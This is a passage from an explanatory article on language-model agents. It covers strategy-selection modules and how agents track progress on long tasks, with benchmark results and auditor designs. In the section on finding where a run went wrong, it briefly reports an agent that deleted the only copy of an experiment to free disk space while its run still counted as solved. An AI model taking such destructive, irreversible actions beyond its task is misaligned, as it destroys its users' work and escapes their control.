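| PlanBench Blocksworld, misleading names | 0.2% | 7.8% | 10.6% | 27.4% |

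The TaskDecomposer's examples described a strategy for the Tower of Hanoi, which could have made the comparison unfair. Mondal and colleagues therefore gave the same strategy to GPT-4 alone, and its best score was 50%.

Mondal and colleagues also removed one part at a time on the three-disk puzzle. Success fell from 74% to 50% without the TaskDecomposer, 32% without the tree search and 27% without the Monitor. Without the Monitor, 31% of moves were illegal, compared with none when it was included. These figures come from only 24 problems. The Blocksworld result doesn't involve choosing a strategy, because they left out both the tree search and the TaskDecomposer, so the gain must have come from the remaining modules, probably mainly the Monitor.

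In one run, the planner failed to solve six of the 24 puzzles. The Monitor, Predictor and Orchestrator made no mistakes, while the Actor and the Evaluator made mistakes in all six and the TaskDecomposer in two. GPT-4 reliably judged whether a move was legal and what it would change, but was much less reliable at judging whether the move was good.

The modular planner used about 43 model calls and 52,000 tokens per three-disk puzzle. Mondal and colleagues didn't give GPT-4 alone the same number of tokens. Still, extra computation probably isn't the main reason for the gain, because a tree search without the extra modules (tree of thoughts) solved only 6%. On Blocksworld with misleading names, a single attempt by the newer model o1-preview solved about twice as many problems as the modular planner.

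### Choosing among ways of reasoning

A strategy module can also choose how a model should work on a question, such as answering once, writing 16 answers and combining them by vote, or running a tree search. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents EPIC, a selector that picks one of 81 such methods before the model starts. EPIC learns a vector for each method and a small network that maps questions into the same space, then picks the method whose vector is closest to the question's.

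This is embedding similarity again, but the training differs from that of a text encoder. EPIC learns from records of which method did best on which question, scored by

λ · accuracy + (1 − λ) · (1 − cost)

where cost is the number of tokens on a scale from 0 to 1. Two questions about triangles may need quite different amounts of work, and an ordinary text embedding would still place them close together.

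Nguyen and colleagues tested EPIC on 500 competition mathematics questions with a 7-billion-parameter model. Their controls are what make the study useful. One picks a method completely at random. Another also picks at random, but chooses each method as often as it was the best one in training. These are the results with λ = 1, when only accuracy counts:

| Choice of method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
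|---|---|---|
| Always one answer | 83.2% | 620 |
| Always 16 answers | 86.8% | 10,036 |
| Random, all methods equally likely | 84.4% | 1,752 |
| Random, at the training frequencies | 87.0% | 10,542 |
| Ordinary classifier | 87.8% | 10,923 |
| EPIC | 89.4% | 6,922 |

EPIC's accuracy was 5.0 points higher than that of the equal-odds random choice. The frequency-matched random choice also gained 2.6 of these points, which come from using methods that are good in general. The other 2.4 points come from matching the method to the question, but they amount to 12 questions out of 500, so chance could explain part of the difference. The reduction in tokens is clearer. With λ = 0.5, EPIC and the frequency-matched choice had almost the same accuracy (86.8% and 86.4%), but EPIC used 2,483 tokens per question and the frequency-matched choice used 5,719.

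Researchers often argue for a selector by counting a question as solved if any of the strategies it could choose solves it. *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that always choosing the right one of four strategies would raise accuracy by up to 40 points. Much of such a gain can be luck. If each of four strategies independently has a 50% chance of solving any question, at least one solves it 94% of the time. That is a gain of 44 points, even though no strategy suits any question better than another. A fairer estimate compares the result with four attempts by a single strategy, counted the same way.

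Some reasoning models change strategy without an external selector. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) found that DeepSeek and Qwen models switched between trying out permutations and eliminating options, depending on the problem's complexity. A selector may help such models less.

### Testing whether a strategy module helps

A builder can find out with a few comparisons on the same tasks:

1. Remove the module and let the language model decide.
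2. Replace the module's choice with a random one, drawn at the frequencies with which the module picks each option.
3. Always use the single option that did best on a separate set of tasks.
4. Give the system without the module as many tokens as the full system uses.

Removing the module shows whether the system needs a module there at all. Replacing its choices with random ones shows whether the choices themselves matter, because a module can help merely by making the system try more things. Mondal and colleagues removed modules but didn't test random choices, so their results can't show whether the modules helped by choosing well or by making the system try more things. Always using one fixed option is often the hardest baseline to beat, as the ten robot skills show.

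If the module writes a plan instead of choosing from a list, the equivalent of a random choice is a plan it wrote for a different situation. For Cicero, the test would give the language model the intended moves from another game and measure how much the score drops. A program should first remove any illegal moves, since otherwise the score could drop because the moves are illegal and not because the strategy is worse.

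A builder needs about 900 tasks per version to reliably detect a small improvement in success rate, such as from 80% to 85%. Fewer are enough if both versions attempt the same tasks and the builder compares only those where their results differ. The result also applies only to the language model tested, so the builder has to repeat the test after every change of model. For example, a module that compensates for illegal moves is no longer useful once the model stops making them.

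## Tracking progress during long agent runs

An agent with a good strategy can still fail because it loses track of what it has already done. A planner in the three-block problem avoids this difficulty because its facts after step 2 place all the blocks on the table, and it can continue without knowing how they got there. An agent that works on a computer or in a kitchen sees only one screen or camera view at a time, so it needs a record of everything it can't currently see.

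### What the record must contain and where to keep it

Halfway through filing an expense claim, an agent needs a record of what the claim requires (one receipt per charge), what the agent has finished (entering the charges), what it has learned (the account code for hotels) and what has failed (the portal rejected a receipt because the file was too large). A single number, such as the latent distance to a goal image, can't hold this information.

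The simplest place to keep a record of progress is the model's context, the text the model reads before each action. Many agents add every action and observation to this text, so it grows with every step, and the model may overlook a line from 200 steps earlier. A summary is shorter, but its writer has to choose what to leave out, and a mistake is hard to notice once the details are gone. An agent can also keep an explicit record outside the model, such as a file that lists each requirement with its status. A program can then put the relevant part into the prompt, and another model or a person can check the record.

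A larger context doesn't solve the problem by itself. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, treats the number of steps in a task, context size and persistent memory as three independent properties. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) describes a shopping agent that first filtered for new items but, after a long search, put a refurbished one in the cart, even though the instruction to buy new was still in its context.

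### How agents lose track

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) is a test of 108 computer tasks, such as filing a reimbursement claim from emails, bank records and an earlier report. A skilled person needs about 1.6 hours for the median task. A task counts as completed only if the final result passes every check, and agents get partial credit for the checks they pass, of which there are about 27 per task. These are the best results of the seven models tested, with at most 500 steps per task:

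| Model | Tasks completed | Partial credit | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $7 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | $4 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. They completed none of the longest tasks, which take more than 163 minutes.

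Newer models do much better. On Steel.dev's leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 77.9% with partial credit and completes 41.7% of tasks, though the tasks and grading were modified. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which took about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took about 75 minutes. The failures described below come from models of mid-2026 or earlier.

It helps to separate two kinds of error. An error within a step is a bad action, such as a click that misses its button. A progress error is a false belief about where the task stands, and it can ruin a run in which every single action works. Agents with a progress error stop early, repeat work or build on something they never checked. *OSWORLD 2.0* describes five types of failure, and three of them are mainly progress errors:

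| Type of failure | Example | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | A chat message changes a purchasing rule, and the agent keeps using the old one | Progress |
| No check of the result | The agent submits an expense report with wrong fields | Progress |
| Forgetting early findings | Exact reimbursement details are gone when the agent needs them | Progress |
| Acting on an old screenshot | The agent clicks where a moving pop-up used to be | Within a step |
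| Weak knowledge of the subject | A support bracket looks right but has the wrong geometry | Mostly within a step |

The agents spent less than 7% of their activity on noticing and repairing their own mistakes.

Wang, Bai and colleagues looked for the point where agents break down as tasks get longer. They added subtasks to tasks in four areas (websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot) and tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 in all four. Success stayed fairly stable for the first added subtasks and then dropped sharply, very early on websites and later in operating systems and databases.

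A language model then sorted the failures into seven categories. Four of these, including planning errors and early mistakes that later steps build on, arise while the agent works and made up 72.5% of failures. The other 27.5% were forgotten constraints, memory limits and false assumptions, which Wang, Bai and colleagues attribute to the agent's design. The split depends on the definitions, since a false assumption could also belong to the first group. The researchers conclude that stronger models alone won't fix these failures, but they tested two models that are now several generations old, so their results can't settle this.

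### Finding the step where a run went wrong

An agent that made a mistake in 1% of its steps and never corrected any would finish a 300-step task only 5% of the time, so long runs depend on correcting mistakes. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how agents recover from mistakes in 2,518 runs from software repair, terminal tasks and data analysis in biology. Human annotators marked the first decision in each run that was wrong given the evidence available at the time.

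After the first mistake, the agent failed to solve the task in 69.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. Invalid commands and repeated actions were common, but most followed from an earlier error. The initial errors were more often in reasoning, planning or memory. In software repair, the next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the rates were 5% and 58%. Some of this clustering may come from difficult stretches of a task, where several steps would have gone wrong anyway.

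The end of a run is a poor place to look for these errors. In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step was correct. A run can also pass its final check after doing damage. In one run that counted as solved, the agent had freed disk space by deleting the only copy of an experiment.

Whether agents recovered from a mistake depended mostly on feedback from the environment. Agents repairing software overlooked their mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test pointed to the error. In terminal tasks, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks.

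Rahman and colleagues also asked six frontier models to find the first mistake in a finished run. The best model found it in 26.8% of the failed software runs and 32.3% of the failed terminal runs. Scout, a verifier with only 4 billion parameters, did better after training on the annotated runs. When Scout chose the best of several attempts at each terminal task, the success rate was 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. Choosing among finished runs doesn't help a run in progress, and it isn't possible for tasks that allow only one attempt, such as sending a payment. About 43% of the failing runs had no single decisive mistake, so a tool that looks for one won't help with them.

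### Replacing finished work with a summary

In *HiAgent* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the language model sets a subgoal before it acts. The prompt contains every action and observation for the current subgoal. When the model decides that the subgoal is finished, a second call summarises those steps and whether the subgoal was reached, and the summary replaces the steps in the prompt. The model can retrieve the full details of an old subgoal if it needs them.

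They tested this with GPT-4-turbo on five kinds of task with a limit of 30 steps: Blocksworld, moving objects between rooms, changing a tyre, mixing cocktails and text adventures. Average success doubled from 21% to 42%, though it stayed at 50% for moving objects between rooms. The share of goal conditions met rose from 38.6% to 62.6%, and the prompts were 35% shorter. The success rates for individual tasks are all multiples of 5%, which suggests ten or twenty problems per task.

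Much of the gain came from setting subgoals. In a separate comparison, setting subgoals while keeping the full history in the prompt raised success by 30 percentage points, and hiding the finished steps added another 20. Together these match the gain on the tyre task, from 10% to 60%, so they probably come from that task alone. They were also measured on an old model, and current models may handle a long history better.

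HiAgent has no independent check that work is finished. The model that did the work makes that decision, and any evidence against it is then no longer in the prompt.

### A robot that writes down its own stage

The same camera image can call for different actions, depending on what the robot has already done. For example, a radio in its gripper looks the same before and after the robot presses the button. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Li and Ye, 2026) therefore gives the robot a short written memory. A vision-language model reads the instruction, the current image and the previous memory, then writes a new memory and the next subtask. A typical memory is that the robot has reached the radio and will pick it up next. A second network turns the subtask into movements.

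The memory model learns from demonstration videos in which people have marked the start and end of each skill. Another model turns these marks into the memory text the robot should write at each moment.

| Task | Stages completed without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on a radio (simulation) | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Sort one package (simulation) | 41.7% | 63.9% |
| Sort four packages (simulation) | 31.3% | 46.9% |
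| Put a block on a plate (real robot) | 62.5% | 66.3% |

Without memory, the robot sometimes went straight from picking up the radio to putting it down. The gains are averages over stages, and they don't always extend to the last stage. With one package, the last stage succeeded 25% of the time both with and without memory. On the real robot, the difference was one more success in 20 trials. Pressing the radio's button failed in 90% of attempts even with memory, because the robot couldn't carry out the step even when it knew what to do next. The only check on the memory is the model's next observation of the scene.

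### Progress as facts that a program can test

*DANLI*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022), is a household agent that stores progress as facts. A trained language model reads the agent's past actions and its conversation with the user, then lists the completed and remaining subgoals. Each subgoal has a fixed form, such as (Bread, isSliced) or (BreadSlice, isPlacedTo, Toaster). The agent also builds a map of the objects it has seen and their condition. A program compares the current subgoal with this map, and a classical planner finds the actions needed to meet any conditions not yet met.

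On a test in unfamiliar rooms, DANLI completed 16.7% of tasks. An agent that learned its actions directly from examples completed 12.3%, even with the true locations of the objects. Listing what was already done helped the model predict what came next, but only slightly. The agent's past actions helped more, and without them the share of correctly predicted objects fell from 81% to 71%. Wrong subgoals still caused 23.3% of the failures. The comparison with the map can't detect them because it tests only whether the stated subgoal holds. If repeated repairs fail, the agent gives up on the subgoal and moves to the next.

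### A separate auditor

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, divide the work among three roles, each a language model with its own context:

1. The manager keeps the record. It lists requirements, files produced and facts learned, and marks each as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. It can't see or touch the computer. It writes one subtask at a time, with criteria for success.
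2. The executor does the subtask. It starts with a fresh context, which the system discards afterwards.
3. The auditor inspects the computer without changing anything and reports what is true. The manager marks a requirement as completed only on the auditor's evidence, never on the executor's word.

In the cleanest comparison, both versions used Qwen 3.7-Plus inside Anthropic's Claude Code. Success rose from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that mix windows and command lines, and from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On OSWorld 2.0, the same model completed 9 of 108 tasks, up from 3, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 12 of a subset of 34 tasks, up from 7. The OSWorld comparisons are less clean because the new system could also use the command line, while the baseline worked through screenshots and clicks.

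Two runs show which progress errors the design prevents. In one, the ordinary agent recognised that a dialog box wasn't responding, but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. With the record, the manager listed the evidence still missing, and later executors collected it another way. In the other, the task required the agent to use the word processor, but the ordinary agent edited the document's underlying code, stopped when the headings looked right, and scored zero. The audited system followed the prescribed steps, and the auditor confirmed the style of all 15 headings.

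The manager, which keeps the record, used only 2% to 8% of the tokens, while auditing used 19% to 38%. The whole system used 2.3 times as many tokens as the baseline on WeaveBench but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench. These tests changed the record, the fresh contexts and the auditing together, so they don't show how much each contributes.

### One wrong mark in a list of five

Suppose the expense claim has four charges and the agent works through this list:

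1. Enter the four charges.
2. Add the account codes.
3. Attach the four receipts.
4. Write the explanation.
5. Submit the claim.

The portal rejects the fourth receipt with a small message, but the agent marks item 3 as done. Each design handles this differently:

| Design | Who updates the record | Who checks it | What happens to the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context | A program adds every action and observation | Nobody | The rejection message is still there, but the model may not look back at it |
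| HiAgent | The language model | The same model | The summary replaces the message, so the mistake lasts unless the summary mentions it |
| Robot's language memory | The vision-language model | The same model, from the next image | The model can correct it only while the list of receipts is in view |
| DANLI | A trained predictor, and a map built from images | A program | The program catches it if there is a subgoal for each receipt |
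| LongHorizon-Harness | The manager | The auditor, by inspecting the portal | The auditor catches it if the criterion is "four receipts attached" |

DANLI's subgoals name types of object, not particular ones, so a subgoal such as (Receipt, isAttachedTo, Claim) could count as met once one receipt is attached. An auditor given the vague criterion "upload the receipts" could make the same mistake. The criterion for each item therefore matters as much as who checks it. The check has to happen before item 5, when the claim is submitted, because the claim may be hard to withdraw afterward.

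In Rahman and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 recognised 82% of failed software runs as failed, and Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 32%. If an agent wrongly marks 5% of items as done, a five-item list contains at least one wrong mark 23% of the time. A checker that catches 82% of the wrong marks lowers this to 4%, and one that catches 32% lowers it only to 16%. GPT-5.5 was also wrong about 39% of the runs it called failed, and a checker like that would send the agent back to redo finished work. Both models judged from a log of the run, which is harder than an auditor's job of opening the portal and counting the receipts.

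### Do stronger models still need the extra structure?

The software around a model that runs its tools and manages its memory is called a harness or scaffold. Many researchers expect stronger models to need less of it. The best evidence for this is *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), in which agents had 24 hours for each of 30 machine-learning competitions. One long session of a plain coding agent matched or beat four elaborate systems with every frontier model tested. One of the elaborate systems was ahead only with the smaller Gemma 4 31B, and that lead was within the margin of error. Extra coordination could also hurt. On 14 tasks, the plain agent won a medal 56% of the time, while three parallel agents that could message each other won one 33% of the time.

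*EdgeBench* (2026) gives similar evidence for a simpler kind of record. In 12-hour runs, the harness made the agent write down a goal and keep it active until the agent had validated the result. This raised GPT-5.4's score from 26.1 to 31.8, but GPT-5.5's only from 42.6 to 43.1. In *RIFT* (2026), where agents rebuild interactive scenes in physics simulators, switching GPT-6 Astra to the Claude Code harness raised its score from 39.7 to 43.8. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56.1 in the same harness, so changing the model made a larger difference than changing the harness.

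Other results show large gains for strong models too. *GAVEL* (2026) checks a language model's plans against an explicit graph of the world and repairs them. On 100 long instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 24.6% and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 38.6% without the graph, and both were nearly perfect with it. Qwen3-4B with the graph solved 75.2%, more than either large model alone. The test covers planning rather than tracking a run, but both require a correct record of the state.

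Ma and colleagues' results fall in between. On 17 game tasks, their system raised the average score of Qwen 3.7-Plus from 0.52 to 0.73 and that of Claude Opus 4.7, the stronger model, from 0.68 to 0.81. Opus used a third fewer tokens with the system than without it, while Qwen used about three times as many.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks and the added structure differ. In the machine-learning competitions, the agent gets a validation score after each experiment, its code and results stay on disk, and a tool registers every submission, so the environment already keeps much of the record. Brilliantov and colleagues also tested search procedures and teams of agents, but not an independent audit of what is done. In an expense claim, a missing receipt causes no visible error, and even a strong model can mistakenly treat the task as finished.

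A builder with a frontier model can therefore start with a plain agent, let it write files and give it tests to run. An auditor is most likely to be worth adding for items that no test or error message covers, and just before an action that the agent can't undo. We still don't know how much an auditor would help the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, because the strongest model in Ma and colleagues' paired comparisons was Claude Opus 4.7.
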